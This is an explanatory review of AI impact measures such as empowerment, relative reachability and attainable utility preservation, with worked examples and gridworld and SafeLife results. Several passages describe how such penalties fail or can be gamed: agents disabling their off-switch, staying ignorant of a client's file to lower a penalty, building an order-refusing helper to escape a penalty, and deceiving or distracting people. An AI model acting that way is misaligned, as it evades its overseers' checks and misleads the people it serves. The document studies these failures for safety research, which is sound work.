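The problem with screenshots affects any measure that depends only on how easily one can tell two futures apart. Suppose an agent fills an empty megabyte of disk space with random noise. The file contains 8 million bits, while the text of action C contains 136. If another program had a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing noise there anyway, the KL divergence for the noise would be about 10 bits, compared with 0.71 for the effect of the email on production. The noise scores higher on both measures, though nobody would notice it unless they ran short of space.

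A measure can also miss a serious loss. To anyone without the key, a properly encrypted backup looks like random noise. If an agent overwrites the backup with real noise, about half the bits change and the company loses its data. A measure that records only whether the disk holds random-looking data detects no change, so it scores the loss as 0.

One reply is that the designer should follow the consequences further. The lost backup eventually stops customers from getting their orders, while the noise leads to nothing. This helps somewhat, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein's features describe the wider world. But the consequences then need scoring too, and counting bits works no better for them. For example, ten customers receiving the wrong colour of pen may be easier to detect than one customer not receiving medicine.

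### Counting only foreseeable effects

The probabilities in Armstrong and Levinstein's measures are the AI's own forecasts, which removes most of the problem with chaos. Moving a box changes where every raindrop in Dhaka falls three months later. But the AI can't tell whether this will bring more rain or less, so it predicts a 50% chance of rain whether or not it moves the box, and the difference is 0.

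Impact can be measured this way only if the measure compares probabilities instead of averaging distances between outcomes. Two fair coins have the same probability of landing heads, but they land differently half the time. An average distance counts those mismatches, which is why the formula for atoms saturates. A formula that Naiff and Goel give as an illustration has the same fault because it takes the expected size of the largest difference in any feature. With 20 features that behave like independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one differs is more than 99.999%, even if the agent has affected none of them.

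Arbital objects that a measure based on forecasts rewards ignorance. In its example, an agent releases a poison without knowing who it will hurt. Suppose the poison will cause 100 extra cancers in a town of 10,000. If the features record each resident separately, each resident's chance of cancer rises by only one percentage point, so the largest change in any single feature is 0.01, compared with 1 for poisoning one known person.

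A designer can fix this case by adding a feature for the total number of cancers in the town. But no feature helps if the agent doesn't know the substance is poisonous, because its forecasts are then the same with and without the release.

An agent may also have a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a client has a 50% chance of renewing a contract if the agent does nothing. An email from the agent will make one kind of client renew and the other kind cancel, depending on something in their file. The agent thinks this client is equally likely to be either kind.

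| What the agent does | Forecast if it sends the email | Forecast if it does not | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the email without reading the file | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads the file and finds that the client will renew | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Reads the file and finds that the client will cancel | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |

The email has the same effect on the client in either case. Reading the file first would make the agent a better assistant, but it adds a penalty to an action that would otherwise have none.

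A better-informed forecaster could calculate the score instead. Armstrong and Levinstein do something like this in one version of the detectability measure, where the AI estimates how far an ideal reasoner's forecasts would differ. The ideal reasoner knows the client, so the email scores 0.5 even if the agent hasn't read the file. But a reasoner with enough information could also predict the weather, and then moving the box would again get an enormous impact score.

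The measure therefore needs a forecaster who knows about poisons and clients but not about raindrops. Courts face a similar question in negligence cases and often ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A designer could adopt a standard like that, but someone would have to decide what a reasonable agent should find out before acting.

### Dependence on the agent's description of the world

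Features may also stop meaning what the designer intended when the agent's understanding changes. In Naiff and Goel's example, a person who loses their religious faith may go from thinking that private blasphemy has enormous consequences to thinking it has none. An agent that learns more about the world could revise its scores just as drastically, and the designer might disagree with the new ones.

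Alexander Turner, who led the work on the stepwise baseline, argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) that impact should not be defined as the amount of change to the world. He writes that rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be a huge change but would not matter to us. He also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus without knowing what anything is made of, and predicts that it would feel just as important as it does to someone who knows about atoms. If so, people don't judge impact by measuring physical change, although some physical change has to happen.

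One commenter replied that a new theory doesn't make old concepts meaningless, because people translate them. A vase is still a vase once you know that it is made of molecules. This is a fair reply for vases, but the translation is not always automatic. Another commenter gave the example of land ownership, which once extended upwards without limit. Nobody needed a more precise definition until there were aeroplanes. If a designer's feature had been "somebody is trespassing on this land", every flight over the land would have counted as a trespass. People changed the definition to allow flights because they wanted air travel, not because the discovery of flight required the change.

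Another reply to Turner is that a useful agent doesn't represent the world atom by atom. It ignores the air it displaces and keeps track of people, because people can affect whether it achieves its goal. Its model of the world would then contain roughly the right features, and the designer would get an impact measure without extra work.

The weakness is that the agent's model keeps what matters for its task, which may differ from what matters to everyone else. An agent that cleans up disks needs to know how large a folder is and when somebody last opened it. It doesn't need to know whether the folder holds a customer's only records, so in its model, deleting those records differs from deleting old screenshots only in how much space it frees.

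## Can impact be measured by the options an action opens or closes?

Most people would say that breaking a vase has more impact than moving it, because a moved vase can be put back but a broken one can no longer hold flowers. A measure of physical change ranks the two actions in the opposite order. Several measures instead compare what an agent could still do after an action with what it could have done otherwise, regardless of how much matter moved.

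### Empowerment

The idea of *empowerment* dates from 2005 and comes from information theory. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. The capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line, is the number of bits a sender can reliably get through it. Here the agent is the sender and the world is the line:

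E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

In this formula, s is the current state, A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the later state. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose its actions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that empowerment therefore depends on the actions available to the agent, not on the ones it takes. To score a single action, a designer has to compare the agent's empowerment with and without that action.

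When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about, as *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) explains. Take a robot in a room that the model describes with two facts: whether the vase is whole, and whether the robot is on the left or the right. At each step the robot can stay, cross the room or break the vase. In two steps it can reach any of the four states, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only the two states with a broken vase, and its empowerment falls to 1 bit.

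Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent for having too much empowerment, because an agent with more control can do more damage. Turner and colleagues object that the result depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. Empowerment also doesn't measure how serious the outcomes are, so a switch that boils a kettle and a switch that launches a missile each give the agent 1 bit.

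The same weakness appears when a designer wants to give people more control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can choose the wrong interface for them, by an arbitrarily large margin. For example, a panel of 1,000 switches for 1,000 useless lamps gives a person 1,000 bits of empowerment, while a panel of four buttons that each do something the person might want gives them 2 bits.

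Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing an agent for any drop in empowerment below the baseline. They objected that empowerment depends only on how many outcomes are available, not on which ones. For example, an agent could take sushi off a conveyor belt and replace it with a vase, which would break when it reached the end of the belt. The agent would lose every future with the vase and gain as many with the sushi, so its empowerment might not change.

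### Reachable states

Another approach is to check whether the agent could get back to the baseline. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount of at most 1, and the maximum is over every way the agent could act. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. The *unreachability* measure is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline.

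If impact is measured by whether an agent can still return to its starting state, breaking one vase scores 1, the maximum, and so does breaking a hundred. "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" (2020) shows why this is dangerous. Suppose an agent is rewarded for staying able to return to the start, but its task is to make an omelette. It loses all of that reward when it breaks the first egg, so it would lose no more of it by setting the kitchen on fire.

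*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent might want to reach, and takes the average loss:

D = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. In the vase room, suppose the robot starts on the left, the vase is whole, and the baseline is to stay put. All four states are then reachable. If the robot breaks the vase, the two states with a whole vase become unreachable. With γ = 1, the reachability of each of those two states falls by 1 and that of the others doesn't fall, so D = 2/4 = 0.5.

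| Action | Unreachability, γ = 1 | Unreachability, γ = 0.9 | Relative reachability, γ = 1 | Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the room | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

With discounting, crossing the room carries a small penalty because some states are now one step further away. The penalty for breaking the vase is ten times as large.

Adding an unrelated fact to the description doesn't change D. If the robot can also switch a lamp on and off, there are eight states and breaking the vase removes four of them, so D is still 0.5. By contrast, each unrelated coin toss halved the score under Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, which takes the largest change in probability.

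A weakness of relative reachability is that each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty. With γ = 1, breaking k vases leaves only 1/2ᵏ of the states reachable. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the eleventh adds about 0.0005. An agent that has broken ten vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest, which is a milder version of the omelette problem. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback.

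### Future tasks

The 2020 paper derives almost the same measure from an assumption about why side effects matter, which is that someone may want the agent to do another task afterwards in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as the goal of a possible future task. In a world without chance, the agent's reward for each task is

γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps the task would take from the actual state, and n′ is the number it would take from the baseline. Suppose γ = 0.9 and putting flowers in the vase would take three steps from the baseline. The agent gets 0.73 for that task if it changes nothing. If it moves the vase so that the task takes five steps, it gets 0.59, and if it breaks the vase, it gets 0. Moving the vase closer still earns 0.73, so the agent gains nothing by improving on the baseline.

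The shortfall from 0.73 equals the loss that relative reachability would count for that state. A reward for being able to return to the start is the special case with only one future task.

### Attainable utility preservation

People often want more than to reach one particular state. They may want a clean floor every day, or as many parts as possible by Friday. In *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, the designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The attainable utility Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ as the null action,

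Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Reward for the agent = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty / Scale

Suppose a storage agent has two auxiliary goals, answering customers' questions and keeping disk space free. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on the first and 5 on the second. If it deletes a customer folder, it could score 4 and 9.

Penalty = |4 − 10| + |9 − 5| = 6 + 4 = 10

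Dividing by the scale of 10 + 5 = 15 gives 0.67. At λ = 1, the deletion must yield at least 0.67 more reward on the main task than doing nothing. Without the division, doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double the penalty, even though the goals would be unchanged.

Relative reachability has the same structure, with one auxiliary goal for each state, but it penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains too, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from escaping shutdown. An agent that has been shut down can attain nothing, so if shutdown is the default, escaping it raises every attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also stop an agent from making changes people would like. In the storage example, 4 of the 10 points come from freeing disk space.

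The auxiliary goals do not have to include what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others. For example, a robot that spills paint across a factory floor makes every goal that requires a clean floor harder to achieve. If the designer's goal is like most goals in this respect, an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a random selection of goals will probably preserve its ability to achieve the designer's goal too.

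Their later work proves that changes the agent can quickly undo have little effect on attainable utility. Suppose every goal gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.97. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within one step, each goal's attainable utility differs by at most 1 between them. If this takes ten steps, the limit is about 8.8, and if the agent can never get back, the difference can be as large as 33.

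### Tests in small worlds

The first experiments used gridworlds, simulated rooms with a few dozen states. In a test called Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. On both routes, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position.

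In a 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that unreachability failed this test with every baseline. It gave both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to the best possible with every baseline, because a box in the corner rules out more states.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests of their own in 2019. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person pacing about, and disabling its own off-switch. It also had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without then putting it back, and leave alone a pallet moving towards a person. They compared AUP with relative reachability and with versions of AUP that each changed one design choice.

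| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

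The table makes relative reachability look worse than it is. The version tested used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and AUP failed the same tests when it used those settings. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and absolute differences. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support the point about losses. With the inaction baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled an off-switch when the penalty covered only losses, but left the switch alone when the penalty also covered gains.

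More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals worked even though the researchers generated them at random and none described the side effects the agent should avoid. They usually generated 30 at a time, but in the crate test, five were enough. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number before one happened to protect the crate.

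λ also had a clear upper limit. Reaching the main goal ended the simulation and reduced every auxiliary goal to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly 1. The reward for finishing was also 1, so with λ above 1, the agent never finished.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task reward on similar rooms and on versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins among boxes. They compared it with two alternatives, no extra reward and a reward for being able to return to the start. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

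| Extra reward | Vase in the way | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't complete the task and still return to the starting state. The reward for returning therefore did not protect the boxes. The future-task reward protected them completely when the researchers could calculate it exactly. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but the neural network that replaced it still removed about two-thirds of the side effects.

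### SafeLife and language-model agents

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a much larger simulation based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. It earns nothing for green cells, and it can easily destroy a green pattern as it passes. SafeLife has billions of states, and small disturbances can spread.

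The environment had too many states to assign each one a random reward, so the researchers let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each observation into a single number. That number became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have been without the agent. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm with no penalty.

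| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers also tried a simple penalty on how far the grid had changed from its starting state. This agent caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks but generally earned less reward. The first result is unsurprising, since the penalty was almost the same as the researchers' measure of side effects. When yellow cells appeared at random, the grid kept changing whatever the agent did, and the agent usually wandered and earned nothing.

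These results support the idea that an agent can protect things nobody told it about, but the researchers could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked so well. More goals had meant fewer side effects in the small rooms, yet in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one. The researchers suspect that attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together, so that one goal can stand in for many. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its main task, which would explain the higher rewards.

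The main comparison tested agents on the same eight environments they had trained in. In a further experiment, every episode took place in a new environment, and agents with the AUP penalty still caused fewer side effects than agents with no penalty. As in the gridworlds, the agents' behavior was sensitive to the penalty's weight. The default was 0.1, agents became more cautious at 0.5, and at higher values they stopped moving.

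Researchers have since built on both AUP and empowerment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* starts from AUP's penalty. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate a form of empowerment for AI agents built on language models, using the text an agent reads and writes. Different texts can describe the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", so their method turns each description into a list of numbers that is close to the lists for other descriptions with the same meaning.

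The estimates were tested on text versions of a gridworld and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. Both are small enough that the right answers can be calculated directly, and the estimates correlated with those answers at 0.80 to 0.94. Actions that led to a new state also scored significantly higher than invalid ones, such as walking into a box.

Song and colleagues present this as a way to evaluate how capable an agent is. As an impact measure it would have an odd baseline, because an action's score is the average of

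log₂ [P(future | state, action) / P(future | state)]

and the lower probability already includes the agent's own habits. Suppose an agent deletes a customer folder in 1% of the situations where it could, and nothing else would delete it. The deletion then scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. An agent that deletes the folder every time scores 0 for it.

### The folder and the email

Relative reachability gives a sensible answer in one respect for action B, deleting the only copy of a customer folder. Suppose the description records only whether the folder exists, and γ = 0.99.

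| How the agent could get the folder back | Relative reachability |
|---|---|
| From the recycle bin, in 1 step | 0.005 |
| From a backup, in 100 steps | 0.32 |
| There is no other copy | 0.5 |

No physical measure would distinguish these cases, because the same bits change on the same disk. But counting states treats all facts as equally important. Deleting a folder of old screenshots with no backup would also score 0.5, as would killing a person if the description recorded only whether that person is alive. AUP can distinguish deleting the customer folder from deleting the screenshots if at least one auxiliary goal depends on customers.

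The measures also use the agent's options as a proxy for everyone else's. If the agent moves the customer folder to a directory that only the agent can read, the company's staff lose access to the folder, but the penalty is close to zero because the agent can still do everything it could do before.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work with a measure of a person's own power, which Heitzig and Potham proposed:

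I = log₂ Σ Cᵍ^ζ

Cᵍ is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it. The sum runs over a list of possible goals, and the exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, favours reliable success over uncertain success. Suppose a clerk has four possible goals and a 90% chance of achieving each. With ζ = 2, the clerk's power is log₂(4 × 0.81) ≈ 1.7. If the agent hides the folder, and this cuts the chance of achieving each of the two goals that need it to 10%, the clerk's power drops to about 0.7. This measure detects the effect that AUP missed, but the designer needs a list of the clerk's possible goals and a model of how the clerk would pursue them.

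The score for action C, the email "Contract approved", depends on what the state describes. If the state lists only the agent's files, sending the email removes no options and scores 0. If it also records which messages the agent has sent, the email scores 0.5, because no later action can unsend it. An email saying "Lunch is at noon." would also score 0.5, for the same reason.

A more useful description would include what the supplier believes. Suppose the supplier can be undecided, believe the customer has approved the contract, or believe the customer has rejected it. If it believes the customer has approved, it buys steel and can't go back to being undecided, although a later rejection could still change its mind. If it believes the customer has rejected the contract, it gives the production slot to another customer and ignores further messages.

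| Message | Positions the supplier could still take | Relative reachability, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Lunch is at noon." | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| "Contract approved" | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| "Contract rejected" | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |

These three messages have the same length and the same minimum energy, but here they get different scores. The scores come from assumptions about the supplier, and someone has to make such assumptions for each recipient. The email also scores 0.33 whether or not anyone has approved the contract, unless the description includes whether it was approved.

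The same choice affects empowerment. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that an agent's influence contributes to its empowerment only if the agent can observe it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future count. The three possible positions give the email agent log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of empowerment if the sensor is on the supplier, but the agent's influence on the supplier adds nothing if the sensor is on the agent's own disk.

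AUP has a similar limitation. Turner and colleagues warned in 2020 that an agent may have distant effects that do not change its attainable utilities. For example, an agent that never deals with the supplier again loses nothing when the supplier shuts its factory.

### The cost of computing options

Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. The room with the vase has 4 states and therefore 16 pairs, but an environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is not practical beyond gridworlds. Empowerment also takes a lot of computation, because calculating it involves trying different mixtures of actions and working out what each would lead to. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as unsuitable for a robot that has to act in real time.

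Researchers usually sample a few tasks or goals instead of using all of them. The future-task agents in 2020 used ten random tasks instead of one for every state, and AUP in SafeLife used a single goal. Each AUP run there took 8 hours on a graphics processor, a small increase over the 6 hours for the agent with no penalty.

Sampling makes the calculation feasible but weakens the guarantee. A sample may leave out the option that matters, whereas an exact sum over all states includes every option the description can express. If one possible goal in a thousand depends on a particular customer folder, a random sample of thirty goals has a 97% chance of including none that do. Sampling works better for damage that affects many goals at once, such as a wrecked factory floor, than for a specific loss like the one caused by action B.

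### Helpers whose power does not count

An agent could build a second agent and let it do the work. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure still detects the result, but AUP and relative reachability measure what the original agent could attain, so they may not count the second agent's abilities.

Suppose an assistant has attainable utilities of 10 and 5 on its two auxiliary goals, and is considering writing a helper program with wide access to the company's systems. If the assistant could give the helper any order, its own attainable utilities might rise to 50 and 40. The penalty would be 75, or 5 after dividing by 15, and the assistant would probably decide against it. But the assistant could instead write a helper that works only on the main task and refuses all other orders. The assistant's attainable utilities would then stay at 10 and 5, and the penalty would be 0, even though the helper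 itself may be able to attain 50 and 40.

The penalty still covers what the helper does to anything the auxiliary goals depend on. If the helper will delete the customer folder, the assistant will be worse at answering customers' questions, and a rollout of the helper's behaviour would show this before the assistant starts the helper. The penalty does not limit the helper's other effects, and a clever enough helper could avoid the penalty for deleting the folder by keeping a private copy for the assistant.

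The designer could also count the helper's options as the assistant's own. This is easy for a program that the assistant wrote and started, but harder for a contractor it hires or an employee it persuades to help. The designer needs a rule for who or what counts as part of the agent, much like the rule for grouping agents that back each other up.

Forbidding the assistant to start other programs would close the simplest version of the loophole, but it would also make many software agents far less useful, since running other programs is much of what they do.

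### Worlds the agent cannot fully see

Critics in 2025 objected that these measures need simple environments in which the agent can observe everything. The experiments largely support this objection, since agents in the gridworlds could observe the whole state and many had a perfect model for predicting outcomes. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had yet tested AUP in a partially observable environment.

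A more basic problem than the lack of tests is that reachability doesn't account for what the agent knows. Suppose the description of the customer folder includes every byte in it, and the agent can write any bytes it likes. After the deletion, some sequence of keystrokes would recreate the folder exactly. Reachability is the maximum over everything the agent could try, including that sequence, even if nobody remembers what the folder contained. With γ = 1, deleting the only copy therefore scores 0.

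A designer could fix this by including the agent's knowledge in the state. An agent that has forgotten a one-megabyte file could restore it only by guessing 8 million bits correctly. Its chance of doing so is effectively zero, so deleting the file gets a high score again. But this fix adds to the number of states, which was already a problem, because it needs a separate state for everything the agent might know or believe.

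Turner and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2019. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make parts, and keep what it learned about how well it could do each. When the agent later took on a more ambitious task, those three skills would be its auxiliary goals, and it would be penalized for breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment. They thought a small set of relevant goals like this might be enough even when the agent can't see everything, but described the idea as speculation. For the email agent, a comparable skill might be getting parts from the supplier on time. The agent would have to learn from past orders how suppliers react to what it writes, and it would see only their replies.

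## Can impact be defined without saying what people value?

Some researchers hoped that anyone could measure impact without knowing what people care about, just as two people can agree on how much energy it took to break a vase even if they disagree about whether the vase was ugly. They call a concept *value-laden* if applying it requires knowing what people care about. Harm is value-laden because it depends on what is good for the person harmed. If impact is value-laden too, a designer has to teach a machine something about human values before the machine can limit its impact.

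### A list of requirements

In 2018, Turner listed 16 requirements for an impact measure that would be safe to use even with an arbitrarily powerful agent. Four of them were that the measure should not depend on the agent's goal, people's values, how the agent describes the world, or what kind of world it is in. He imagined a definition that humans, aliens and even intelligent patterns in the Game of Life would agree on.

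The measures described so far fail many of the requirements, as these examples illustrate.

| Requirement | A measure that fails it |
|---|---|
| It does not depend on people's values | GPT-4o's ratings of how badly objects tolerate contact |
| It does not depend on how the agent describes the world | Movement of atoms, once the agent concludes that there are only quarks |
| Larger impacts score higher | Ability to return to the start, which scores one broken vase the same as a hundred |
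| Impacts that are harder to undo score higher | Movement of atoms, which scores moving a vase above breaking it |
| The agent has no reason to undo the result of its task | Any measure of change in either direction that uses the inaction baseline |
| Building a helper that has a high impact scores as high as having the impact directly | Attainable utility preservation, if the helper takes no orders from the agent |

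Turner had two reasons for keeping people's values out of the measure. First, designers want a limit on impact in case they fail to teach an agent what people value. If the limit depends on that same teaching, it can fail too. Second, if designers could reliably measure whether a change was good or bad, the agent could maximise good changes, and nobody would need to limit its impact.

Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, pointed out a gap in the list. Suppose the agent's utility can never exceed 1 and doing nothing earns 0. A measure that assigns a penalty of 2 to every action except doing nothing leaves the agent with at most −1 whenever it acts, so it never acts. Shah argued that this measure meets every requirement except the one that a measure express a natural, clearly defined concept. He wanted to add a requirement that the agent still be able to do useful work. In July 2020,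 Turner withdrew the list as a way of grading measures and referred readers to his later account.

### Impact as a change in what someone can get

That account is in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of posts that Turner published under his online name. It argues that an event has an impact on someone, and so feels like a big deal to them, if it changes their ability to get what they want. Attainable utility preservation applies the same idea to an agent's own goals.

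Some events affect this ability for almost any agent. An asteroid hitting the Earth would ruin the plans of people who want to end poverty and of people who only want to collect stamps, because it would kill them. Turner calls this *objective impact*. He uses *value impact* for the effect of events that matter only to agents with particular goals. For example, he imagines robots that care only about collecting pebbles. If every pebble turned into a block of obsidian, the robots would be devastated, but most humans would not mind. The robots would also be indifferent to news that people were being tortured on a distant planet, which would horrify humans.

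Many events have both kinds of impact. A promotion brings more money, which helps with nearly any goal, and different work, which matters only to someone who cares about that work.

"Objective" here means only that the impact doesn't depend on the agent's goals, though it still depends on the agent's circumstances. Finding $100 helps the finder with almost any goal but does nothing for a stranger on another continent. Some agents are exceptions. For example, an agent that considers every outcome equally good loses nothing in the asteroid strike.

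The distinction may explain why attainable utility preservation worked with random auxiliary goals. In Turner's theory, power helps with nearly any goal, so a large gain or loss of power can be detected whichever goals the designer picks.

The evidence for the account is mostly introspection. Turner reported that the thought experiments had worked for the 20 or so people he showed them to. A reader of *Attainable Utility Theory*, one of the posts in the series, worried that the claim was tautological. Turner agreed, but thought it worth stating because earlier work had focused on disruption to the agent's environment and rarely mentioned people's ability to get what they want.

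They did not work for everyone. One reader imagined a distant planet on which joy and suffering exactly cancel out, and which nobody can influence. He thought the planet's destruction would feel like a big deal even though it changed nothing he could attain. Turner replied that to him it would feel like learning a fact. Turner said the same about a taxi driver who doesn't mind where he drives. When the passenger announces the address, the driver's plans change completely, but he is just as able to get what he wants. Another reader thought "impact" should mean just such a change of plans.

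A designer using the account also has to choose between protecting what people can get and protecting what they believe they can get. In the discussion of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a commenter described people who care about the happiness of ghosts. An agent that protects what these people believe they can achieve can succeed by deceiving them, but if it protects what they can really achieve, someone has to define what that means when there are no ghosts. Turner added the case of a person about to drive off a cliff. Noticing the cliff would lower the person's estimate of their prospects, so an agent that protects the estimate has a reason to distract them.

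Action C, the email "Contract approved", raises the same problem. If the email is false, the supplier believes its prospects have improved when they have worsened. Turner accepted that his formulas were not ready to be used as an agent's explicit objective. He hoped that penalizing an agent for gaining or losing power would stop it from obstructing people, even without an exact definition of what people want.

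### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Shah doubted that a measure could be objective and safe while leaving the agent able to do anything useful. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at Go highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, but an objective measure would give it the same score whatever people valued.

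Suppose an agent may take any action that scores B or less. If AlphaGo scores above B, the limit forbids a program that is harmless in the actual world. Otherwise, the limit permits a catastrophe in the imagined one. The same argument applies to any action that would be useful under one set of values and catastrophic under another, which is nearly every action if people could have valued anything at all.

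Turner replied that human goals are not like that. People could lose to an AI at Go and still be able to win later, for instance by switching it off. He thought real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, while milder setbacks do not. He also challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and said he had not yet seen an example.

This reply narrows the range of values the measure has to handle, since it only has to be safe for people who can recover from most setbacks, rather than for every imaginable population. That assumes far less than a list of what people care about, but it is still an assumption about their values.

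It also has exceptions. Another participant suggested that people may want extreme suffering never to happen, even inside computer simulations. Switching the computer off afterwards would not make up for it. Turner agreed that attainable utility preservation does not prevent suffering in simulations that an agent runs as part of its own thinking, but he considered this a separate problem. He doubted that people's goals really take the form "never", because any past instance, anywhere, would already have made such a goal impossible to meet.

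A different critic argued that the useful actions may have as much impact as the dangerous ones. He wanted AI systems to negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new technology, all of which would change the world a great deal. He expected a gradual disaster, in which people lose track of events and come to depend on machines they no longer direct. He was unsure why this would involve more objective impact than the outcome he wanted. Turner answered that limiting how much each agent could change the world would at least slow such a drift.

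Turner later suspected, with low confidence, that a designer may have to give up large effects, rely on a fixed description of the world, or make assumptions about values. His own method gives up large effects.

### A cure for cancer and a cruel message

Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose an agent could publish a cure, and a designer scores impact by counting the lives an action changes. The cure scores ten million for its first year. A new disease that killed ten million people would get the same score, so no cap on the score could permit the cure and forbid the disease.

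Turner's account avoids this if it distinguishes gains from losses. The cure greatly increases people's ability to get what they want, and the disease destroys it. But attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses. When a reader pointed out that large impacts could be desirable, Turner agreed and said people generally complain about large impacts only when they dislike them.

A small change can also be terrible. Suppose a care robot tells a woman with severe memory loss every evening that her husband has just died. She grieves for an hour and has forgotten by morning. The sound of its words carries less than a thousandth of a joule. The next day she can do everything she could do before, so the evening scores close to zero on a measure of lost options. She also recovers completely from the setback, so Turner's reply about Go would seem to excuse it. His definition of impact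 does count it, but only if the designer knows that she doesn't want to grieve.

### Counterfactual harm

If a designer needs to know what people value anyway, one option is to measure harm directly. Many philosophers use the *counterfactual comparative account*, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not done it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula:

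h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

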